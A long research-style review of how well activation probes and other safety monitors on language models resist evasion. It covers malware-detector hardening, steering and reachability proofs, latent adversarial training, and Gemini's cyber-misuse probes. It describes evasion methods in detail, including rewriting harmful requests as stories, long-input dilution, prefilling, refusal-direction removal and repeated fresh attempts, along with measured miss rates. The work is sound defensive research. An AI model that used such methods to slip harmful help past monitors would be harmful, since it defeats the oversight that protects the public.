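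In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) hardened an Android malware detector in feature space, deliberately ignoring the limits that side effects impose. They trained it against a combination of attack methods and added a second model to spot unusual inputs. On one dataset, the system kept at least 83% accuracy under 27 attacks and lost about 2 points when there was no attack. It did much worse against an attacker who could imitate ten or more benign apps and submit the best result. Still, this is decent evidence that feature-space hardening can work when the attacks used in training are broad enough.

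Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, instead limited attacks to changes a real attacker could make. They studied a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as which files it opened and which commands it ran. Their attacker could add entries to the report and replace most kinds of entry, but couldn't remove any, because removing one would mean rewriting the malware's source code, which the researchers left out of scope.

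With up to 1,000 changes allowed, 73.8% of attacks on the original model succeeded. Hardening with the usual gradient-based attack reduced this only to 72.2%. After 15 rounds of hardening with feasible changes, no attacks succeeded, and accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%.

But the researchers made these changes to the reports, not to the programs. They estimated that altering and rerunning the programs would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for the reports, and they checked by hand on a few programs that the changes were possible. So this was also feature-space hardening, but with better rules about what the attacker can do. It is a more useful model for activation monitors because it suggests that a test with accurate rules doesn't have to run every attack on the real object. The success rate of zero applies only to attackers who stick to the listed changes,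 and the malware came from just three families.

### What the 2026 studies add

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested transfer in both directions. Its Windows detector turns each program into an image and classifies the image. A feature-space attack that slightly altered every pixel evaded the original detector 100% of the time. MalGuise, which alters the program without changing what it does, succeeded only 13% of the time.

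Hardening against the pixel attack gave no consistent protection against MalGuise, the only attack in the study that produced working malware. Hardening against MalGuise reduced its success rate from 13% to about 5%, but the pixel attack still succeeded every time. Someone who ran only the feature-space test would have wrongly concluded that hardening against MalGuise was worthless. The 13% may understate the real danger, since MalGuise evaded a different detector more than 90% of the time and a better attack might do the same here.

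Hardening with feasible changes also has a limit, which *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) showed for seven Android detectors. Its attacker adds code fragments from benign apps, as Pierazzi's did, but chooses them with reinforcement learning. Hardening with this attacker reduced its success rate to 9.9%. Hardening with a simpler attack, which always adds the fragment that looks best at that moment, left the learned attacker succeeding 62.4% of the time. The simpler attack kept choosing the same few fragments, so the detectors were trained on less varied examples.

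The group then hardened the detectors with only half of the fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. Every fragment was the same general kind of change, and the defender had simply not trained on some of them. (The experiment applied each fragment's calculated effect to the feature vector, so it also depends on those calculations, which Scano and colleagues found to be too low in the earlier Android attack.)

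Feature-space hardening can protect against real attacks, and hardening with real attacks can fail, depending on how well the training examples cover what attackers do. None of these studies offers a way to measure that coverage without some real attacks for comparison. For activation monitors, a test that edits activations therefore needs at least a sample of real conversations that evade the monitor, to check whether the edits change the activations in similar ways.

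### What a conserved feature would be in a language model

For an activation monitor, a conserved feature would be a part of the internal state that the model needs in order to give the harmful answer. To explain how to break into a certain kind of network, a model presumably has to represent facts about that network, but it is much less clear that the model has to represent the user as malicious. A probe that detects malicious intent could therefore be very accurate and still rely on a feature an attacker can remove.

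The counterpart to the deletion test is to remove the component from the activations and see whether the model can still give a useful harmful answer. A refusal or a bad answer isn't enough to show that the attack needs the component, because removing it can break the model for unrelated reasons by pushing it into a state it never normally reaches. As with the PDFs, the researcher should also try replacing the component with its value from a harmless conversation. After either change, the model should still be able to answer harmless questions of similar difficulty. If it can't, the component may be like the page tree, which a PDF needs whether or not it is malicious.

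Activations are continuous, which adds a difficulty that the PDF detectors mostly avoided. Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for binary features and suspected that continuous ones would be harder. A component of an activation vector can be weak without being absent, so the researcher has to find the lowest strength m at which the model still gives a useful harmful answer. A monitor that flags every conversation at or above m would then catch every successful attack, and its false positive rate would be the share of harmless conversations that reach m.

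Suppose that a component's strength averages 5 in harmful conversations and 0 in harmless ones, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A threshold of 2.5 misclassifies only 0.6% of each group. But if an attacker can lower the strength to 0.5 and still get the answer, the threshold has to drop to 0.5 to catch that attack, and the monitor then flags 31% of harmless conversations. With the threshold at 2.5, the probe's accuracy on the original conversations is 99.4% whether the lowest strength that still gets the attacker an answer is 0.5 or 4, so a researcher can't use that accuracy to work out how low an attacker can go.

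The hardest problem is that a model might have two ways to produce the same answer and need only one of them. The PDF test changed one feature at a time. If a test on the model did the same, removing either one alone wouldn't change the answer, so neither would look conserved. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) discusses the equivalent in Windows programs, where an attacker can replace one system function with another that does the same job. The swap changes the count for each function but not their total. A monitor might similarly have to combine several directions in the activations that serve the same purpose.

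A component could also pass every removal test and still not be conserved, because some unusual request might lead the model to the same answer by a route nobody has tried. Researchers would have to search for such requests, and each failed search would make it more credible that the component is conserved, without proving it. The typing errors that David and colleagues studied, a small example of what a search can find, weakened the last-token probe without changing the substance of most replies, so at least some of what the probe relied on was probably not conserved.

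## Activation steering and the internal states a prompt can produce

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute the vector as a difference in means, as Goodfire did for reward hacking. One example is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the resulting "refusal" direction makes many chat models answer requests they would normally refuse.

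Whether users could get a steered model's answers with the right prompt, as people often assume, depends on the model's reachable set. This is the set of activations that inputs allowed by the interface can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost never belong to the reachable set for text. The proof covers only exact matches, though, and an attacker can evade a monitor without one.

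### Each prompt has its own internal state

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost never give a model the same activation vector at their last tokens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

To prove it, take two prompts s and s′ and treat the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

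h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The operations inside a transformer are smooth enough to make h real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. So if the two prompts give different vectors for even one setting of the weights, they give different vectors for almost every setting. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting, for instance by having one attention head copy information from the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region that has volume into a set that has none.

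The group also looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to work out the prompt from them. The group's algorithm does this one token at a time. The first token alone determines the first vector, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error. But it needs activations that some prompt produced, so it can't find a prompt for an arbitrary edited vector.

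### Why steered states miss every prompt

The activation vectors that text can produce are finite in number, so they are isolated points in a space that contains infinitely many others. Steering starts at one of the points and adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength λ:

steered activation = F(earlier steered activations, current token) + λv

Here F is the model's usual computation. Adding a steering vector would yield another state that some prompt can produce only if the vector exactly equaled the difference between that state and the original one.

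Mishra and colleagues prove three versions of this. For a randomly chosen steering vector v, the probability that a steered activation equals any prompt's activation is zero (Theorem 4.2). The proof replaces h with the squared distance between a steered activation and another prompt's unsteered activation, as a function of θ and v. This new function equals h when v is zero, and h isn't zero everywhere, so the new function isn't either.

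In practice, researchers compute steering vectors from the model itself rather than choosing them at random. Theorem 4.4 covers vectors computed as a difference in means. Such a vector is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same argument works if the steered and ordinary activations differ for at least one setting of the weights. The construction of that setting assumes that the prompts used to compute the vector vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra's group considers this true of all practical prompt sets, but chat models put the same formatting tokens at the start of every prompt. This looks like a gap in the proof but not much reason to doubt the result.

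Theorem 4.5 deals with a vector chosen to make one steered activation equal another prompt's activation. The two sequences' activations then almost surely differ at the next token, because steering adds the same vector there but matching them would require a different one.

All three proofs treat activations as real numbers, but computers store each number with a limited number of bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. A token from a 128,000-word vocabulary carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 4,000 tokens than there are possible vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector at their last token. This doesn't show that any prompt reaches a steered state, but it means that long prompts on real hardware can't be treated as a few points in a vast empty space. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover quantization,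 which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In their experiments, a 4-bit version of one model gave similar results to the original.

### Experiments on small models

Mishra's group tested three chat models with half a billion to about a billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

The inversion algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When the researchers made it pick the nearest token anyway, it mostly reproduced the original request, and the model answered that request as it normally would. Steering had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of any other prompt the algorithm tried.

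This test is narrow. At the first position, text can produce only as many vectors as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so a failure there rules out very few prompts. The algorithm also assumes that the prompt it searches for is as long as the original, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that length.

The group therefore tried longer prompts, which placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the real one. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B refused less often, but its activations were further from the steered state than with no examples. The other two models showed a similar but flatter trend. In another test, the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

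Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and prompting work differently inside the model, which seems right. But this offers little reassurance to someone running a monitor, because the long prompts got past refusal while the model's activations stayed far from the steered state. Even if no prompt can reach a steered state, a prompt might still produce the same effect.

The group also compared steering with a simple prompt attack that forces the model's reply to begin with a particular word. They tested both on seven models, using 572 harmful requests. One was a version of Llama-3-8B that had gone through latent adversarial training. The table shows how often each model answered.

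| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |

Steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on all seven models, so its success rate barely distinguished between them. A tester who used only steering would have rated the first two models about equally vulnerable, even though the prompt attack never worked on one and almost always worked on the other.

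These figures measure refusal, not evasion of a monitor. An answer counted as a success if it contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, whether or not it was useful. The 0% comes from a single fixed attack, and someone who adapted the prompt to the hardened model might do better. Still, the comparison supports the group's recommendation that benchmarks report vulnerability to prompts and to steering separately.

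### What an attacker needs instead of an exact match

A linear probe does not flag any activation vector that scores below its threshold, and those vectors fill half of the space. Suppose a probe adds the two numbers in an activation vector and flags any total above 3, and prompts can produce only whole numbers. A harmful request at (4, 3) scores 7. Steering might move it to (1.4, 0.3), which scores 1.7 but which no prompt can produce. A prompt that produces (1, 1) scores 2 and also gets past the probe, provided the model still gives the harmful answer.

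A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² different 20-token prompts. Many of them score below the threshold, as ordinary harmless requests do. It is still unknown whether any of those also gets a useful harmful answer, and none of the three theorems helps settle this.

Theorem 4.2 also applies to steering vectors of any length. If a researcher adds a random vector a billionth as long as the activation, the theorem still implies that no prompt can produce the result exactly, but the model will almost certainly behave as it did before. Mishra and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered *behaviour*, because they have shown only that no prompt produces exactly the same activations.

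A more useful result would say how close prompts can get. If a steered activation x̃ scores below the threshold by a margin m, any prompt with an activation x close enough to it will also pass, because

|w · x − w · x̃| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x − x̃‖

A prompt that produces an internal state within m/‖w‖ of the steered state therefore evades the probe. Mishra's group leaves the study of this kind of closeness to future work. Even a proof that no prompt comes that close wouldn't rule out evasion, because the attacker might find a prompt that produces a quite different state with a low probe score.

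### The case for tests that edit activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), who developed latent adversarial training, knew that it uses internal states no input can produce, and they saw this as an advantage. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* says explicitly that the method is not meant to defend against someone with access to a model's activations. Its purpose is to prepare models for attacks that nobody has thought of. Searching all possible inputs for failures is hopeless, but many different inputs might cause failures through similar internal states, and those states could be easier to find by editing the activations directly.

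Their method splits the model into early layers f and later layers g. For each training example x with correct output y, an attacker looks for the edit δ that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that damage:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Latent adversarial training adds an edit δ, of size at most ε, to the model's internal activations, whereas ordinary adversarial training adds δ to the input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later targeted version that aims the edits at particular harmful behaviours.

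Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on attacks they hadn't used in training, using a score that combined accuracy on ordinary examples with accuracy under attack. For an image classifier, the improvement was 68% greater than with ordinary adversarial training. For a text classifier, it was only 1.1% greater, and the comparison method there also edited vectors (the ones that represent input tokens), so neither method trained on attacks written as text. In some configurations, latent adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to a hidden trigger the researchers had planted. So the method can help against real inputs, but the evidence is much weaker for text than for images.

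Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should test models with tampering attacks, which are stronger than prompts, just as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. A search for harmful prompts can show only that a model is at least as bad as the worst behavior the search elicits. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, similarly argue that auditors need access to a model's internals.

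Che's group trained 64 versions of Llama-3-8B to lose knowledge of dangerous biology, added one from earlier work, and tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed prompt attacks that the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models. These results are good evidence that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do to this kind of defence.

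The estimate can be very cautious. The model that had lost the knowledge most cleanly scored 26% on a biology test without an attack, 28% under the best prompt attack and 66% under the best tampering attack. Che's data don't show whether better prompts could close some of that gap.

The evidence for activation edits is weaker than the evidence for fine-tuning. Models that were more vulnerable to edited activations also tended to be more vulnerable to the group's five prompt attacks. But for the institute's attacks, the only clear correlations left were with two ways of changing the weights, removing some of them and fine-tuning on harmless text. All the models came from Llama-3-8B, and the study didn't test monitors.

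Che's and Mishra's positions can be reconciled. Mishra's group warns against assuming that users can do whatever steering can, while Che's group warns against concluding from a failed search for prompts that users can't do something. Both warnings are sound, and a developer assessing how well a monitor will hold up against users has to heed both.

### When a monitor's success against edits is informative

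By Pierazzi's first theorem, a monitor that no permitted edit can evade is also safe from real inputs, as long as the permitted edits include every change that real inputs can make. For an activation monitor, the edits must therefore cover the reachable set, meaning every internal state that a prompt can produce. If they also include unreachable states, an edit may evade a monitor that no real input can evade, but a monitor that withstands every edit is still safe from real inputs.

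A linear probe always fails such a test if the edits have no limit, and with a distance limit it may pass only because the limit is too tight. A better restriction is to count an edit as successful only if the model still gives a useful harmful answer when it continues from the edited state. This excludes edits that evade the probe by breaking the model, without assuming anything about how far a prompt can move the activations. If a thorough search under that rule, with no distance limit, found no successful edits, developers would have good reason to trust the monitor against prompts.

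The typing errors that David and colleagues studied suggest that small distances don't correspond to small changes in meaning, which makes a distance limit harder to defend. *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post from Zenity Labs, the security company where they work, reports that a single typo rotates the activation vector by more than the angle between two unrelated prompts. This comparison is misleading, because the first angle comes from the token with the typo and the second from the last token of the message. David and colleagues also measured several changes at the last token of the user's turn in Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a fairer comparison.

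| Change to the text | Tokens between the change and the reading | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° |
| Full stop instead of a question mark | 1 | 7.9° |
| Slash instead of a question mark | 1 | 26.4° |
| A different prompt | – | 34.6° |

The edits hardly change a vector's length R, so a rotation of θ moves it a distance of about 2R sin(θ/2). A typo ten tokens back moves the last token's vector by 0.08R, a slash in place of the question mark moves it by 0.46R, and an entirely different prompt moves it by 0.59R. A limit of 0.3R would therefore rule out the slash, which any reader would ignore. The misspelled token's own vector rotates by about 50°, a distance of 0.85R. A limit of 0.85R at every token would allow the typo, but it would also allow a typical switch to a different prompt at the last token.

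How far the activations move thus depends heavily on where the change is and where the probe reads, and only loosely on meaning. It also depends on the layer. The closest prompts in Nikolaou's test were about 600 times further apart after the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B than after the first, so the same numerical limit would be far stricter after the last layer.

Casper and colleagues tried rescaling the distance to account for differences between neurons and found no clear benefit. They also kept every edited activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples. This prevents absurd values, but an unusual prompt may produce values outside that range. For a monitor, it would be better to measure how far successful rewrites of real requests move the activations at the layer and tokens the probe reads, and to set the limit well beyond that. The limit would still depend on how good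 those rewrites were.

### How the interface changes the reachable set

In Mishra's theorems, any string of tokens counts as a prompt, including strings with formatting tokens that a chat user can't enter and strings in which someone other than the model wrote part of its reply. A chat user can produce a smaller set of internal states, because the model chooses the words of its own turn.

Some interfaces let a customer write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Prefilling adds internal states in which the model has apparently already begun to comply. The forced first word in Mishra's comparison, a very short prefill, raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 3.8% to 92.8%. A result from a product without prefilling may therefore not hold for the same model in a product that allows it.

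Prefilling also affects which parts of a conversation a monitor needs to read. A prefill comes after the user's message, so a probe that reads only that message gives the same score with or without it. If some wording of a request scores low but the model refuses it, a prefill may still get the model to answer. A probe that also reads the reply might catch this.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes a probe on the first tokens of the reply for this reason. In November 2026, Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said that the paper's original experimental results were not supported. The paper's theoretical point still stands. A defence that acts only when activations at one layer leave a region typical of harmless requests can't detect an attack that stays inside that region. This is nearly true by definition, and the practical question is whether the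 interface gives an attacker enough control to stay there.

Images give much more control than text. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show that the limit on text comes from its fixed list of tokens, and that the layers themselves impose almost none. In most modern transformers, each layer computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

where LN rescales its input to a bounded size. The update f(LN(x)) is then bounded too. To reach a target y, an attacker needs an x that equals y − f(LN(x)). Because the update can't grow without limit, the right-hand side maps some large enough ball into itself, and a classical theorem by Brouwer guarantees that a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one point where it is. That point is the required x. So someone who could set the input vectors freely could produce any activations at all. Casper and colleagues had written that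 some internal states are unreachable because layers can't usually produce every output. For these transformers that explanation is wrong, though the conclusion holds for text because of the tokens.

Jiang and Haghtalab note that their result doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts. It also doesn't apply directly to images, because a user controls the pixels, not the vectors that an image encoder makes from them. But experiments suggest that controlling the pixels is enough to imitate steering. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) computed images that affect a model much as a steering vector does. They scored refusal by how strongly a model preferred a refusing answer over a compliant one. In LLaVA-1.5, a steering vector lowered the score from 64.3 to 33.4, and a single image used with many different prompts lowered it to 41.7. In Idefics2, the vector lowered it from 52.0 to 30.0, and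 the image lowered it to 23.1.

Neither model had a monitor. The scores compare two given answers, so they don't show that an attacker would get useful help. The researchers also needed the models' weights to compute the images. The follow-up, *VISOR++* (2025), reports one image that imitates steering in two models but has only weak effects on models it wasn't made for. An outsider who can't get the weights of the target model, or of a very similar one, would therefore find the attack much harder. Still, a test that edits activations is considerably closer to what a capable user could do when the model accepts images than when it accepts only text.

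Developers can also limit how an attacker can change the vector a probe reads. David and colleagues added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, read the probe at the end of the passage, where most of a typo's effect has faded, and discarded the passage before the model replied. Typing errors reduced their last-token probe's detection by 12 percentage points without the passage and by 0.6 with it. They tested this only against typing errors, and an attacker who knew about the passage could look for wording that still affects the probe at the end of it.

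## Gemini's cyber-misuse probes, tested with rewritten requests

Google's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from requests for help defending a network. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes only on activations recorded while the model processed text that a user could send. The tests therefore included no internal states that prompts can't reach, and the results already reflected the side effects of rewording a request.

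The probes read the user's input but not the model's reply. Google can therefore act before the model writes anything, but the probes can't catch a request whose harm shows only in the reply. The group leaves output monitoring to future work.

### How the designs combine tokens

All the probes read one layer, halfway up the model, and differ mainly in how they combine tokens. This matters because the group trained them on short inputs, while Gemini accepts about a million tokens. The simplest design averages a linear score over all n tokens:

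score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

The long harmless inputs in the test average more than 900,000 tokens. The group built the long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of ordinary code. Averaging dilutes such a request almost to nothing, and the probe design that uses it missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

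score = Σ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is token j's activation after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector q sets the token's weight, and v sets the value being weighted. The full probe adds up several such scores. If each token of a 200-token harmful request gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 83% of the total weight among 800 ordinary tokens but only 0.4% among 900,000.

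The plain attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones, although nobody had optimised the long attacks against it. Programmers often paste large amounts of code into a model, so an attacker could evade this probe by accident.

Taking the maximum over tokens avoids the dilution:

score = max over j of (v · yⱼ)

However, a longer input gives the maximum more chances to exceed the threshold by accident. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a harmless input would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but false alarms still rose with length in the results. One maximum-based design flagged 1.88% of ordinary short requests and 43.97% of harmless long inputs.

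The group's selected probe is a compromise, adapted from a design used by McKenzie and colleagues. It computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and takes the highest result. The window size doesn't change with input length, and a single odd token is usually averaged with nine others. This probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of harmless long inputs.

The Google group also tested an earlier remedy from Anthropic, a moving average, giving each new token half the weight. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked but made training 22 times as expensive.

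Real inputs can also differ from training data in ways other than length. David and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to test five probe designs based on Kramár's classification. When they held out one dataset from training and tested on it, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 77% and 81%, before they added any typing errors.

### How the group chose the thresholds

The group trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, and kept the long inputs, existing jailbreaks and rewritten requests for the final test. No prompt appears in more than one split, and the ordinary traffic used for training came from a different Google product than that used for testing. The group also discarded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request matched one in the training data. These precautions make the results much more credible than a test on data similar to the training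 data would.

To choose a threshold, the group minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False positives on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, and missed attacks have a weight of 5. A weight of 2 applies to false positives on "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened. The paper's main description of the splits puts only ordinary short requests and short attacks in the validation data, so in practice the threshold minimises

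(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false positives reduces the miss rate by more than 10 points. This tradeoff is reasonable for a product where attacks are rare, but it means a determined attacker faces a monitor with a high threshold.

An earlier version of the rule gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The design selected under that version missed 69.61% of rewritten requests and flagged 0.37% of harmless long inputs, compared with 42.46% and 1.23% under the final rule. The group trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the copy with the best validation score, so the two rules may also have picked different copies. Either way, changing how Google valued false positives lowered the miss rate by 27 percentage points against the same attack.

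The paper ranks its monitors by overall test error, which uses the same weights. The published figures fit a calculation that averages the errors within each of the three groups and then weights the groups by 50, 2 and 5. Rewritten requests are one of five kinds of attack in the last group, so they account for only 1/57 of the total. If the selected probe had missed every rewritten request, its test error would have risen from 2.64% to about 3.65%. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of which probe is hardest to evade.

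### Rewriting a request and checking the answer

The group made the rewritten set by having Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each short attack into a story or scenario that naturally includes the original request. The rewriter might remove the harmful content by mistake, so the group also checked the answer.

The group gives the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training. An automatic judge then compares this version's answer with the target model's answer to the rewritten request. The attack succeeds only if the monitor doesn't flag the rewritten request and the target's answer is at least as harmful as the other answer.

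This is a good way to require that a rewritten misuse request keep its original meaning, and it also ties success to the difficulty of the original request. Otherwise, a rewriter could look successful by turning hard requests into easy ones.

The standard could be too strict, because an attacker might be satisfied with slightly less than the unrestricted model gives, or might collect the information through several modest questions whose individual answers don't match the full one. It could also be too lenient, because a language model can rate a wrong answer as harmful. Anthropic's tests with human attackers, who need a usable answer, address this second problem more directly.

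The paper also doesn't say whether the 431 rewritten requests in the test include any whose answers failed the check, so the check's effect on the headline miss rates is unclear. The published miss rates for the original short attacks also fit a set of 431, which suggests that each request was rewritten once and none were discarded. In that case, the 42.46% miss rate includes some requests that evaded the probe but didn't get the attacker a harmful answer. In a separate experiment on 100 requests, the best version of the rewriter both evaded the monitor and got a harmful answer in 26% of attempts, but the paper doesn't identify the monitor.

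### What the probes missed

The table shows the share of harmless inputs each monitor flagged and the share of attacks it missed. The last row shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the group prompted to read and classify the text.

| Monitor | Short harmless, flagged | Long harmless, flagged | Long attacks, missed | Existing jailbreaks, missed | Rewritten requests, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
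| Linear average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.88% | 43.97% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.94% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Rolling windows in training, maximum in use | 0.5% | 1.85% | 1.73% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

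The group automatically applied existing jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, to its short attacks. The selected probe missed 8.58% of the short attacks without a jailbreak and 2.41% with one. The jailbreaks were designed to make models comply rather than to evade a probe, and they seem to have made the requests easier for this probe to recognise, perhaps because they add text that looks suspicious. A developer who tested only existing jailbreaks would have concluded that this probe was very hard to evade.

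Gemini 2.5 Flash also missed 8.58% of the original short attacks. It missed 20.65% of the rewritten attacks, while the selected probe missed 42.46%. Rewriting hurt both monitors, but it hurt the probe much more. With 431 requests, sampling error is about 5 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference.

This weakness doesn't seem to be inherent in probes. The same rolling-window design missed 22.97% of rewritten requests when it used the maximum over single tokens after training, and its false positive rates were similar. The group preferred the selected version because the single-token results had much larger error bars. A version of the selected design with twenty attention heads instead of ten missed 50.58%. Probes with similar overall scores can thus have miss rates on rewritten requests that differ by more than a factor of two.

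The design that missed only 3.94% of the rewrites also flagged almost half of the harmless long inputs and 70.49% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It may have caught the rewrites because it flags almost any long or unusual text about security. The test included no harmless requests rewritten as stories in the same way, so its results don't show whether this is why.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) included that control. The researchers tested monitors of 15 open models on rewritten versions of both harmful and harmless requests, and set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. Monitoring the last token before the reply caught 44% of the harmful requests, while the models themselves refused 32%. But part of that gain came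 from requests where the model had hedged or refused in words that the researchers' search for refusal phrases missed, so its reply was counted as an answer. An attacker gets little from such a reply, so flagging the request adds little protection.

### Why refining the attacks didn't help

Kramár's group began with a more elaborate attacker that had ten turns per request. After each turn, it learned whether it had got past the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer, and it could use this feedback to revise its next attempt. The group ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests.

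It then compared this with making a fresh first attempt each time. If M of the 20 first attempts at a request succeeded, the estimated chance that at least one of T fresh attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − M/20)ᵀ

With 5 successes out of 20, for example, ten fresh attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Summed over all 100 requests, fresh attempts beat refinement for every number of turns above one. If anything, the estimate understates the success of fresh attempts. A request with a true success rate of 2% will usually show no successes in 20 attempts, so the formula estimates a zero chance of success, although ten attempts would succeed at least once 18% of the time.

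The group also improved the rewriter's instructions using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly modifies a program and keeps the best versions. This raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%, but making fresh attempts still worked better than refining earlier ones. When the attacker was shown a few successes and failures from other runs, refinement worked better, but by a negligible margin. The group therefore settled on a single rewrite per request.

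This shows that one attacker made poor use of feedback, which is weak evidence about attackers in general. With up to 256 queries per objective, Alfano and colleagues' backtracking attacker succeeded on 84% of 100 harmful objectives on Beam, compared with 54% for PAIR, the iterative method on which Kramár's group modelled its own attacker. Alfano's group didn't compare its attacker with simple repetition, and the defences it attacked didn't include the new probe.

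Because fresh attempts can succeed, a test with one rewrite per request also understates what a user who keeps trying can do. The size of the gap depends on how much the success rate varies between requests. If every request had the same 26% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 95% of requests, but if 26% of requests always worked and the rest never did, ten attempts would still succeed on only 26%.

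In Alfano's replay of recorded attacks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without a flag. They were spread over 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, down from 77 without the probe. For an attacker who needs only one answer, the number of behaviours matters more than the share of attempts that succeed.

### Adding a language model behind the probe

Kramár's group also tested cascades with two thresholds. A cascade allows a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to a language model for a decision. The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Another setting beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

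The second stage can't catch a rewritten request that scores below the lower threshold, because the language model never receives it. A developer can lower that threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that a first stage can reasonably flag more traffic when it escalates requests instead of refusing them. Kramár's group chose its cascade thresholds to minimise overall error and doesn't report how many rewritten requests the cascades missed.

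The table allows a rough estimate of the miss rate for a simpler cascade, in which Flash makes the final classification of every request the probe flags. An attack evades this cascade if either monitor misses it. With the maximum-based design that missed 3.94% of the rewrites, the cascade would miss between 20.65% and 24.59%, depending on how much the two monitors' misses overlap. With the selected probe at its published threshold, the cascade would miss between 42.46% and 63.11%.

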